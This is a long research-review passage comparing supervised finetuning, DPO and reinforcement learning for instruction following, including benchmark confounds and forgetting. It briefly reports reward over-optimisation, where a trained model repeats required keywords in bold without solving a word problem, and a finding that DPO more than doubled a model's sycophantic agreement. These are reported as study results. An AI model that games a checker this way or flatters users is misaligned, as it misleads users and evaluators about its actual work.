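Newer tests spread constraints over a conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to 4,501 multi-turn dialogues in eight languages. *SEQUOR* (2026) counts a turn as a success only if the answer meets every constraint still in force. Such scores fall quickly as constraints accumulate. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, meets five at once only 59% of the time.

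*ComplexIF* (November 2026) concludes that following many constraints over many turns is "far from solved, even for frontier models". But the models it tested met 90.6% of the requirements that users routinely state, such as keeping to a persona, more than twice their rate on constraints a program could check. Low scores on checkable constraints may therefore exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use.

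Scores also depend heavily on the layout of the prompt. Goldstein and colleagues had models draft documents with constraints attached either to particular sections or to the whole text. When the constraints applied to sections, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 and the much weaker GPT-5 nano averaged 0.59. When they applied to the whole text, both models averaged 0.71, and no model exceeded 0.85 on any set of these tasks.

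IFEval and IFBench also give no credit for doing the main task. Pyatkin and colleagues further trained a version of Tülu 3 8B that had been through SFT and DPO, using verifiable rewards for meeting constraints. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one over-optimised answer they show, to a word problem about the price of flowers, the model repeats the required keywords in bold and never solves the problem. Whether the extra training appears to have improved the model therefore depends on which of the two benchmarks a researcher uses. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model's score to the verifiable rewards, the model scored 86.1 on IFEval and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, a much better balance.

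### Generalisation and variety

The generalisation gap is a model's score on prompts like those in its training data minus its score on out-of-distribution prompts. Kirk and colleagues measured the first score on new instructions they generated in the same way as the training set, and the second on AlpacaEval's prompts and a set of instructions with several steps that build on each other. A model that scores 50% and 45% has a smaller gap than one that scores 70% and 60% but is worse on both kinds of prompt, so the gap is hard to interpret without the two scores.

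The gap between a model's IFEval and IFBench scores also reflects both how well the model generalises and how the tests differ in difficulty. Before its constraint training, the Tülu model scored 55.6 points lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Afterwards the difference was 47.6 points, even though the training had included IFEval's own constraint types. Much of that difference is probably due to IFBench being harder. Comparing two methods' gaps on the same pair of tests is therefore more informative than looking at one method's gap alone.

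Researchers measure the diversity of a model's answers in two ways. Within-prompt diversity is how much the answers differ when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. Kirk and colleagues measured it by sampling 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and averaging over the prompts. Across-prompt diversity is how much answers to different prompts differ, which they measured by comparing one answer from each prompt. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question, but tailors that answer to the question, would score low on within-prompt diversity and could still score high on across-prompt diversity. A model that gives every answer the same opening and structure will tend to score low on both.

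Three metrics are in common use for both:

- Distinct word sequences: the number of different sequences in the answers, which Kirk and colleagues averaged over lengths of one to five words. They adjusted the count because longer answers naturally repeat more words.
- Embedding similarity: a separate model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and the diversity score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors.
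- Entailment: another model judges whether sentences from different answers imply or contradict each other. Contradictions raise the score and implications lower it.

The answers "People went to the Moon" and "Humans travelled to the Moon" look fairly varied by the first metric, because seven of their ten words are distinct. The other two metrics should show very little variety, because the answers mean almost the same thing and each implies the other. None of the three measures quality. Random words would score well on the first, and a true answer paired with a false one would score well on the third. Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, which also increases variety, so the temperature has to be the same for every model.

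### When can a difference be put down to the method?

If an RLHF model beats an SFT model on one of these measures, researchers can attribute the difference to RLHF only if the comparison uses the same base model, the same prompts, matched data or annotation cost, matched tuning effort, checkpoints from throughout training, and a judge unrelated to the reward model.

The choice of base model can affect an instruction-following score more than the training method does. When Pyatkin and colleagues ran the same constraint training from several base models, the final IFEval score was 88.2 with Llama 3.1 and 70.4 with OLMo 2, a difference of 17.8 points. When they compared methods starting from a single SFT model, DPO scored 76.9 and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scored 85.8, a difference of 8.9 points. If they had used OLMo 2 for the reinforcement learning and Llama 3.1 for DPO,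 the ranking could easily have been reversed.

Differences between prompts can also bias a comparison in less obvious ways. Another of their experiments changed the numbers in the constraints between training and testing, for example by training a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing it on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's own range. If the reinforcement learning prompts happen to be closer to the test than the SFT prompts are, RLHF will appear to cause gains that come from the prompts. InstructGPT used a different set of prompts for each of its three steps, so this problem could have affected its results.

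Matching the amount of data is awkward because SFT uses demonstrations and RLHF uses comparisons between answers. Suppose a demonstration takes ten minutes to write and a comparison takes one minute. At that rate, 10,000 demonstrations take about 1,670 hours and 10,000 comparisons take about 170, so a study can match the number of examples or the hours of labour, but not both. RLHF also usually starts from an SFT model, so comparing the model before and after RLHF mixes the effect of the method with the effect of any extra training. A fairer control would continue SFT with the same extra budget.

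A fair comparison also depends on who wrote the SFT training answers. Kirk and colleagues took their instruction-following models from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project whose SFT answers came from text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI had already trained with RLHF. SFT on such answers can pass on caution, style or a lack of variety that RLHF produced, so a researcher might attribute these traits to SFT or miss a difference between the two methods. Text-davinci-003 also wrote the reference answers for the instruction-following tests. An SFT model that imitated it perfectly would therefore win only about half the time, while RLHF could use human preferences to do better.

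Pyatkin and colleagues' comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning has a similar weakness, although both methods used the same prompts, starting model and checking programs. The DPO pairs consisted of answers from five other models, while reinforcement learning used the policy's own answers. The 8.9 points therefore reflect the combined effect of the algorithm and the on-policy data.

A method that gets more tuning than its baseline can score higher by chance alone. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be about 1.9 points above the mean. A team that tries 20 settings for its new method and one for the baseline, then picks the best setting by test score, can expect to report a gain of that size even if the methods are equally good.

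Without intermediate checkpoints, researchers cannot tell which stage changed the model. Tülu 3 8B scored 72.8 on IFEval after SFT, 81.1 after DPO, and 82.4 after the final reinforcement learning, so most of the rise came with DPO. The choice of checkpoint within a stage can also change which method scores higher. Suppose, hypothetically, that SFT peaks at 60 and then overfits down to 55, while RLHF finishes at its peak of 58. RLHF scores higher if researchers compare the last checkpoints, but SFT scores higher if they use separate validation prompts to choose the best checkpoint from each.

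Finally, a judge related to the reward model will overstate RLHF's gains. Suppose a judge picks answers with headings 60% of the time when quality is equal, and developers train the reward model on that judge's choices. A policy that learns only to add headings will then win 60% of comparisons. The same problem arises when programs supply the reward. Ren and colleagues rewarded models partly for meeting checkable constraints, including JSON formatting and the number of words in capitals, both of which IFEval tests. Their distilled 7-billion-parameter model gained 10 points on IFEval but lost 0.3 on AgentIF, a test of instruction-following in agent tasks. Goldstein and colleagues used the same scoring function for training and their benchmark, so they also tested their models on AdvancedIF, which has expert-written prompts and criteria.

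## What does preference training add, and how much supervised finetuning does it need?

People and model judges usually prefer a model's answers after preference training to its answers after SFT alone. The effect on how well the model follows explicit constraints depends on the preference data. Preference training works better when it starts from an SFT model than from a base model, although in small experiments a thousand demonstrations were enough for the SFT stage.

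### The InstructGPT comparison

Ouyang and colleagues made the first well-known comparison on general instructions. Labellers compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They rated the models trained with PPO, the reinforcement learning step of RLHF, highest, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with examples of good answers in its prompt, and plain GPT-3. They preferred the largest RLHF model's answers to the SFT model's about 73% of the time. They even preferred the smallest RLHF model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion.

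A good prompt narrows the gap without any training. The RLHF model's win rate over GPT-3 was 85%, but it fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for such prompts, and the team kept the one with the highest reward-model score. The win rates are hard to place on one scale. If the SFT model is better than prompted GPT-3, the RLHF model should beat it less often than it beats prompted GPT-3. But it beat the SFT model 73% of the time (±2 points) and prompted GPT-3 71% of the time (±4 points). These margins of error overlap, so the difference between prompting and SFT is less certain than the ranking suggests.

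The 73% figure also has two confounds. The first is that RLHF used far more human data. Besides the 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, it used the 33,000 rankings, or about 200,000 pairs even if each ranking had only four answers. Ouyang and colleagues did not give an SFT model an equal amount of extra labelling, so the 73% reflects both the method and the additional data.

The other confound is that the team used the reward model to choose the final SFT model. They trained for 16 passes through the demonstrations. Loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest after one pass, but reward-model scores and human ratings improved with further training. Selecting the baseline with preference data probably made it stronger, in which case RLHF's lead over an SFT model built without such data would have been larger than 73% implies. The two confounds bias the comparison in opposite directions, and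 we can't tell from the experiment which is larger.

Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers who had produced no training data preferred the RLHF models at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests that the models had not simply learned the tastes of their training labellers. Reward models trained on some groups of labellers also predicted the choices of a left-out group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

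The same experiment shows how much the choice of demonstrations matters. The researchers also ran SFT on GPT-3 separately with about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. The FLAN and T0 models won only 30% and 27% of comparisons against the SFT model trained on 13,000 prompts. Both collections lean towards tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

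### Dividing a fixed budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) dealt with the unequal data by fixing the total number of training examples and varying how many were demonstrations. For instance, a budget of 10,000 examples with a 25% SFT share meant 2,500 demonstrations followed by 7,500 preference examples. They tried SFT shares of 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, in more than 1,000 training runs.

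Each run trained a model for one of four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following constraints or solving grade-school mathematics problems. IFEval measured constraint following, with each constraint scored separately.

These experiments tested DPO and, in some runs, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), but not RLHF. Neither DPO nor KTO needs a reward model, and KTO learns from answers marked good or bad. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Every model had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and most runs used Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B.

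With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, results improved as the share of preference data rose, as long as some SFT remained. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with 75% used for SFT. These tasks don't include constraint-following, so the fourfold reduction in data may not apply to it.

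Counting examples ignores any difference in price between a demonstration and a preference label. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o produce the mathematics data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. Published estimates for human work were closer, at $0.50 to $1 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a preference label. The researchers recalculated the results for cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:5, and under most of them it was still better to spend most of the money on preference data after some initial SFT. SFT did better only when the budget was small or a demonstration was much cheaper than a preference label.

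This accounting leaves out the 1,000 worked solutions used for SFT on the Llama model that generated the answers in the mathematics preference data. Even the runs with a 0% SFT share therefore depended on demonstrations, though a different model was trained on them.

### The cold start

Preference training usually worked poorly without SFT. When Raghavendra and colleagues applied DPO directly to base models, the smaller ones improved little or not at all on any task. With enough data, the larger ones improved at constraint-following and summarisation, but they made only modest progress in mathematics. The researchers call this the cold-start problem.

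They then fixed the budget at 10,000 examples and compared SFT shares of 10%, 1% and 0% on Llama 3.1 8B. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before preference training improved mathematics results by 15–20%. Adding SFT improved constraint-following only gradually, so the mathematics result is not evidence that instruction-following needs the same initial step.

One test problem shows what the demonstrations changed. One pair of heels costs $33, another costs twice as much, and together they cost $5 less than a pair of boots. How much do the boots cost? The correct answer is $104.

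- The base model answered $200, with no working.
- After 10,000 preference examples and no SFT, the model wrote out numbered steps, but they soon became the same meaningless line over and over, and it never reached an answer.
- After 1,000 demonstrations alone, it set the problem out properly and then subtracted the $5 when it should have added it, giving $94.
- After 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 preference examples, it answered $104.

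The researchers read 50 answers from each model and found the same general pattern. Preference training alone encouraged some step-by-step reasoning but did not teach the required format. Answers from the model trained only on preferences averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data. The average was 446 when the model was first finetuned on 1,000 demonstrations.

Their explanation is that DPO penalises movement away from the reference model, which in these runs was a base model that often answered without any working. SFT gives DPO a reference model that already solves problems step by step. Lowering $\beta$, which weakens the penalty, only slightly improved the mathematics scores of models trained without SFT. The DPO loss may be another reason, because training can reduce it by making the rejected answer less likely while the preferred one stays improbable. SFT directly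 raises the probability of a good answer.

Constraint-following probably needs less of this help because a base model already writes paragraphs and lists. The model still has to learn which to use and when to stop, and a preference between two ordinary pieces of text can teach some of that.

### Is a little SFT enough?

The argument that very little SFT suffices goes back to the 2023 paper "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment", which produced a capable assistant using SFT on a small, carefully chosen set of examples and no RLHF. The paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that finetuning mainly teaches it the style and format in which to use them.

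Several of the results above fit this argument. A prompt alone made GPT-3 much better at following instructions, and 1,000 demonstrations were enough to teach Llama the format of a worked solution. But the boots problem shows the argument's limit, because after SFT the model had the right format and still got the sum wrong. In a summary of his research, Raghavendra writes that a little SFT teaches a model to reason in steps, though not always correctly, and preference training then improves its accuracy. A preference example provides a weaker training signal than a demonstration, so it helps if the model has already learned the format.

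His earlier paper, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), found that performance keeps improving with more SFT data but follows a power law, so each further improvement of the same proportion requires multiplying the size of the dataset again. This is a reasonable argument for moving to preference data at some stage, but not for stopping at a thousand demonstrations.

The disagreement arose partly because "superficial" is vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces the word with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on a task. The hypothesis then becomes that a pretrained model makes this program drastically shorter. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction-following, programs of a few kilobytes (a kilobyte holds about 170 words of English) could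 adapt pretrained models to perform strongly.

The same experiments also show what finetuning contributes. Across the training checkpoints studied, getting strong performance from a pretrained model often required a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training (SFT and whatever follows it), less than a kilobyte was enough. So the pretrained model could reach this performance, but often only with a great deal of added information, which post-training built into the model. I would not call that superficial in the everyday sense, although it is consistent with the formal version of the hypothesis.

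The amount of SFT data is also a poor guide to its effect unless you also consider its content. While developing its Olmo 3 models, the Allen Institute for AI added one kind of data at a time to a basic SFT mix (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Adding constraint-following examples raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1 and left AlpacaEval almost unchanged, at 5.5. Adding real conversations between users and chatbots instead raised AlpacaEval from 5.8 to 19.2 and lowered IFEval slightly, to 59.7.

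### Reinforcement learning on the same demonstrations

InstructGPT's lead over SFT could have come from its extra labels or from training on the model's own answers. One way to separate these explanations is to run reinforcement learning on the SFT data itself, as *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) does. For each prompt in a set of 100,000 demonstrations, the model writes eight answers. Each answer's reward is its cosine similarity to the demonstration, computed with a separate embedding model. A paraphrase of the demonstration can therefore score nearly as well as a copy, whereas SFT would lower the paraphrase's probability.

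RLSR (reinforcement learning with supervised reward) uses no preference data and no reward model trained on preferences, so it is not RLHF. It is also not reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

In the headline result, Qwen2.5 7B trained on the Infinity dataset had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval of 21.0% after SFT, 26.3% after RLSR and 30.7% after SFT followed by RLSR. Across three base models and two datasets, RLSR alone beat SFT alone on this measure in four of six cases, and SFT followed by RLSR beat SFT alone in all six. These results used a small embedding model. With a much larger one, RLSR alone beat SFT alone in five of the six cases.

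The ranking is different on IFEval. The table shows the results for the other dataset, a sample of Tülu demonstrations, again with the small embedding model.

| Base model | Test | Base | SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval | 0.2 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 18.0 | 58.4 | 20.6 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlpacaEval | 9.0 | 8.3 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
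| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 42.0 | 56.7 | 53.6 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | AlpacaEval | 6.0 | 14.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | IFEval | 49.2 | 68.2 | 60.3 | 75.5 |

RLSR alone doubled Llama's AlpacaEval score relative to SFT, but its IFEval score barely moved from the base model's. Llama's AlpacaEval answers averaged more than 26,000 characters before RLSR and about 1,200 after. The model had learned to give an answer and stop, which may help explain the AlpacaEval gain. The reward provided much less signal about constraints, because an answer with one forbidden comma, or twenty words over the limit, means almost the same as one that complies and so has almost the same embedding. SFT doesn't have this problem, because it trains on every token of demonstrations that presumably met their constraints.

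It's less clear why RLSR improved IFEval when it followed SFT. The reward was no more sensitive to constraints than before. Perhaps shorter and less rambling answers break fewer constraints.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair to SFT. Wang and colleagues adjusted RLSR's learning rate for each family of models but used a single rate for SFT throughout. RLSR also needed more computation, and they ran no control that continued SFT with the same extra budget. Still, the combined method had an advantage in all six cases, which is hard to explain by tuning alone. This is fair evidence that a model can learn more from the same demonstrations by training on its own answers after SFT.

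### What each stage contributed in recent open models

Some laboratories now publish a model's scores after every stage of training. Ettinger and colleagues report the scores below for Olmo 3. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which uses mostly verifiable rewards, plus a model judge for ordinary conversation. None of the stages is RLHF in the strict sense. "Instruct" models answer directly, and "Think" models reason at length first.

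| Model | Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| 7B Instruct | IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| 7B Instruct | IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| 32B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| 32B Instruct | IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| 32B Instruct | IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B Think | IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
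| 7B Think | IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |

DPO produced all of the gain on AlpacaEval, where a model judges overall quality, and the reinforcement learning stage reversed some of it. On IFEval, DPO barely changed the score or slightly lowered it. Most of the improvement came during the reinforcement learning stage, which included tens of thousands of prompts with checkable constraints.

In Tülu 3, by contrast, most of the rise on IFEval came during DPO. The preference data may explain the difference. The Tülu 3 project built preference pairs specifically for constraint-following, which Raghavendra and colleagues also used, whereas many of Olmo's pairs contrast a strong model with a weak one. The higher starting scores of Olmo's SFT models can't explain the difference, since reinforcement learning still raised those scores.

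Those pairs come from a method called delta learning. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B writes the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B writes the rejected one. In a test on a 7B Think model that averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks, DPO on such pairs raised the average to 72.9, while SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered it to 64.5. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the preferred answers were worse than the demonstrations the model had already seen, so it had nothing to gain from imitating them. It could still learn from comparing them with much worse answers.

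On IFEval, however, the DPO model's score fell from 79.7 to 75.2. The strong and weak Qwen models that wrote the answer pairs were also closer on IFEval than on any of the other nine benchmarks, 25 points apart compared with 55 and 76 on the two coding tests. DPO may mainly teach whatever distinguishes the two answers in a pair, so the small gap could help explain the drop. It doesn't explain everything, though, because the score on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, also fell, by 1.1 points, despite a gap of 49.

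Preference training can also teach behavior that nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning.

Ettinger and colleagues also tried skipping DPO. The 7B Think model scored 82.8 on IFEval when reinforcement learning directly followed SFT, and 82.3 with DPO in between. Its average over all ten benchmarks was 71.9 without DPO and 74.1 with it. These were single runs, so the half-point difference on IFEval isn't meaningful, but the model clearly didn't need DPO to do as well on that test.

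*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.2 million SFT examples and 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo's 7B Instruct model. That is a ratio of SFT to preference data of more than 8 to 1, whereas *Balancing the Budget* favours about 1 to 3. The two don't necessarily conflict. Olmo's demonstrations had to cover many skills, including using software tools, and other models wrote many of them cheaply. Its developers also didn't choose the ratio by testing alternatives under a fixed budget.

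Ren and colleagues also found, in experiments on constraint-following, that more SFT can do little for a model that has already been finetuned. They trained a reward model, without human preferences, to tell answers written with a given constraint in the prompt from answers written without it, and combined its scores with those of programs that check answers. On FollowBench, another test of constraint-following, reinforcement learning with these rewards raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's score from 55.1 to 57.5, while SFT lowered it to 54.0. On CFBench, reinforcement learning raised the score from 47 to 52, while SFT lowered it to 43.

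Reports on RLHF proper are rarer. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, describe NVIDIA models that went through SFT, then RLHF with a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs, then several rounds of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. From the end of SFT to the end of all reinforcement learning, the 8B model rose from 70.0 to 87.9 on ArenaHard (scored by a model judge), from 70.8 to 90.2 on IFEval and from 21.2 to 40.8 on IFBench. Not all of these gains came from RLHF, because one of the later rounds trained directly on checkable constraints. The researchers credit RLHF with making answers less wordy and repetitive, which left the model more room to reason within its length limit.

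The same caution applies to a model called Evon. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares Evon's SFT version with a version after 40 steps of reinforcement learning. Scores rose from 66.4 to 82.8 on IFEval and from 21.7 to 44.3 on IFBench, but fell slightly on a Hindi version of IFEval, from 52.7 to 50.6.

Differences in the order of training stages make it harder to credit any one stage, because a later stage has less left to improve and more that it can damage. Olmo 3 was trained with DPO before reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the open models examined in *Represented but misread* (2026), was trained with DPO afterwards.

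NVIDIA's developers encountered that damage in their next model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that running RLHF in both of the model's modes, with and without lengthy reasoning, slightly raised some benchmark scores but markedly worsened instruction-following. The model could not fully recover its gains from an earlier stage with verifiable rewards, so the developers restricted RLHF to the reasoning mode. Yet *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which NVIDIA published a month later, describes RLHF as a separate stage after the other reinforcement learning, partly aimed at improving instruction-following. Both choices make sense if RLHF improves only the parts of instruction-following that its reward model scores. A reward model that mainly scores helpfulness may favour a fuller answer even when it exceeds the user's word limit.

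## Which method carries over to new instructions, and which damages old abilities?

RLHF seems to carry over to unfamiliar instructions better than SFT, but the direct evidence comes mainly from one study of small models. There is more evidence about forgetting, though most of it is indirect. SFT on a narrow task often damages abilities a model already had. Reinforcement learning usually damages them less, but nearly all the experiments that found this used verifiable rewards, and RLHF did weaken some of InstructGPT's existing abilities.

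### A direct test of RLHF

Kirk and colleagues compared three systems built on Meta's LLaMA 7B base model: an SFT model, the same model after RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. Best-of-16 uses the reward model without changing the policy, so it helps separate the benefit of having a reward model from the benefit of training on its scores.

GPT-4 judged the answers to the three sets of instructions described earlier: familiar ones, AlpacaEval and multi-step requests called sequential instructions. The sequential instructions were the hardest. One was to summarise the history of the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance today.

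RLHF had the highest win rate on all three sets, followed by best-of-16 and then SFT. Its advantage in generalisation gap, the drop from familiar instructions, was less consistent. RLHF had a clearly smaller gap only on the sequential instructions, while on AlpacaEval all three systems dropped by about the same amount. When GPT-4 compared the systems' answers directly, RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions, which suggests a small advantage that the gap did not show. Best-of-16 showed a similar rise, so some of this advantage may come from the reward model alone.

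The result has several possible confounds. The SFT model learned from the answers of text-davinci-003, so the experiment compared RLHF with imitation of another RLHF model. The RLHF model also benefited from human preference data that the SFT model never received. RLHF models also tended to write longer answers. On a request with several steps, a longer answer may cover a step that a shorter one omits, or it may score higher only because the judge favors length.

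Kirk and colleagues also trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. Best-of-16 did best on both kinds of text, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three got worse by a similar amount on news, so RLHF had no special advantage in generalisation. The reward model transferred well, agreeing with human choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries, where people also agreed with each other less often. The researchers concluded that best-of-16 did worse on news because the SFT model wrote worse candidates, not because the reward model chose badly among them.

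Kirk and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human labellers on 25 news articles. GPT-4 gave the RLHF summaries a win rate of 24% against the reference summaries and the SFT summaries 8%, while the human labellers gave both 30%. The sample is too small to overturn the main result, but RLHF's lead on news may partly reflect how GPT-4 judges summaries. The researchers did not repeat this comparison for instructions and relied on earlier work validating GPT-4 as a judge.

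### When the rules change after training

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) reported a much sharper contrast, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They gave Llama 3.2 Vision 11B some initial SFT, then continued training with either more SFT or PPO, using the same amount of compute for each.

In one task, a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to follow a route through city streets. It learned to give compass directions such as "north", but the test required relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt stated the current rule each time, so both tasks tested whether the model would follow a changed instruction. In separate experiments, the researchers kept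 the rules the same and changed what the model saw, for example by training on black suits and testing on red ones.

| What changed between training and test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values (images) | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Type of direction (text) | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Type of direction (images) | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
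| Colour of the cards (images) | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City (images) | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

All scores are percentages. For the two rows on directions, they give the share of individual steps that were correct.

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to come from worse navigation alone. The SFT model probably kept giving compass directions even though the prompt asked for left and right.

Reinforcement learning improved performance much less on the card game, and the gain depended on letting the model revise its equation after a message from the checking program. With ten rounds of checking, training raised the score under the new card values by 5.99 points. With one round, it raised the score by only 0.48 points. The single-round result may be more relevant to assistants, since users usually want the first answer to be right.

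Reinforcement learning also depended on how much SFT came before it. Every run on the card game that started directly from the base model failed, because the checker could not score the model's long, rambling replies. When the starting model had been through too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new rules.

### SFT can carry over too

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that whether SFT carries over depends on the length of training, the data and the strength of the model. They ran SFT on the base version of Qwen3 14B with about 20,000 mathematics problems. A larger Qwen model had written solutions with long reasoning for these problems, and the researchers kept only the solutions that reached the right answer.

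After one pass through the data, mathematics scores had improved greatly but scores on IFEval and AlpacaEval had fallen, which resembled earlier evidence against SFT. After eight passes, the model had recovered and was better than the base model in areas it had not trained on. Its score rose from 37.5 to 55.1 on a coding test, from 44.1 to 63.3 on graduate-level science questions and from 64.2 to 68.9 on IFEval.

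Repetition mattered more than the number of different examples. With the number of training steps held fixed, the model scored 63.4 on IFEval after training on 2,500 examples eight times, and 59.8 after training on 20,000 examples once. InstructGPT's SFT model also benefited from repeated passes.

The table shows IFEval scores, counted by constraint, for three base models after SFT on different data.

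| SFT data | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 8B | InternLM2.5 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 54.8 | 51.1 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 68.9 | 56.6 | 46.9 |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 71.7 | 63.7 | 52.6 |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 52.8 | 37.8 | 39.1 |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 61.3 | 52.3 | 39.6 |

Training on the human-written solutions, which were short and sometimes skipped steps, lowered IFEval scores by 11 to 17 points. Training on good solutions to the same problems, with the long reasoning removed, raised the scores for every model. But the long reasoning did the most to improve mathematics. The 14B model scored 66.0 on a competition test with it and 17.0 without it. Even training on the arithmetic game raised the competition score from 14.7 to 41.7, though it lowered IFEval. SFT can therefore make a model better at reasoning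 in general but worse at following instructions, which a single verdict on whether it "generalises" hides.

Model strength also mattered. Training a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on the same mathematics data produced small gains or losses on every benchmark. Ren and colleagues suggest that weak models copy the length of the demonstrations without learning the methods in them.

Two 2026 papers also trace the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning to data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* reports that SFT on a carefully mixed dataset did much better than SFT on one written entirely by a larger model. It also reports that SFT generalised far better when it had as many correct solutions to learn from as reinforcement learning did. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, which covers models that take both images and text, proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the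 gap.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same problems and for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, and results on general abilities were mixed. The researchers did not match total computation between the two methods, and they warn that a different reward could change the ranking.

None of this work used human feedback. On the card game, a program could check exactly whether an equation was right. Kirk and colleagues' reward model disagreed with human choices about a quarter of the time, even on familiar text. If reinforcement learning helps a policy apply what it learned to new prompts, it may also carry over the reward model's mistakes. The work on SFT also complicates the case for RLHF, because an SFT baseline trained too briefly or on poor demonstrations would make RLHF's advantage on new instructions look larger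 than it is.

### How much does narrow SFT damage?

Ren and colleagues started from base models, which have less skill at following instructions to lose than assistants do. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 specialised SFT models with their starting models, several of which were already assistants.

The average prompt-level IFEval score fell from 71.3 to 52.7 in eight models specialised in mathematics, and from 75.0 to 45.1 in eight coding models. Three further models, trained to estimate nutrients from English descriptions of meals, had trouble recognising when a message was unrelated to food, and one replied to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate estimate. When users described a meal in another language and asked for a reply in that language, the share of replies in the right language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%.

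Tang and colleagues found a workaround that needs no training. They showed the specialist's answer to the original model and asked it to write the final reply. For the mathematics models, this brought the IFEval score back to 69.8 and kept most of the improvement in mathematics, but it requires running two models for each request.

These figures show how much damage narrow SFT can do, but not whether reinforcement learning would have done less. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by training the same base models on the same data with each. Both methods raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on a standard mathematics benchmark by similar amounts, from 40.0 to 69.2 with SFT and to 71.4 with reinforcement learning. On a test of common sense, the model's score fell from 77.6 to 30.1 after SFT, but only to 76.1 after reinforcement learning.

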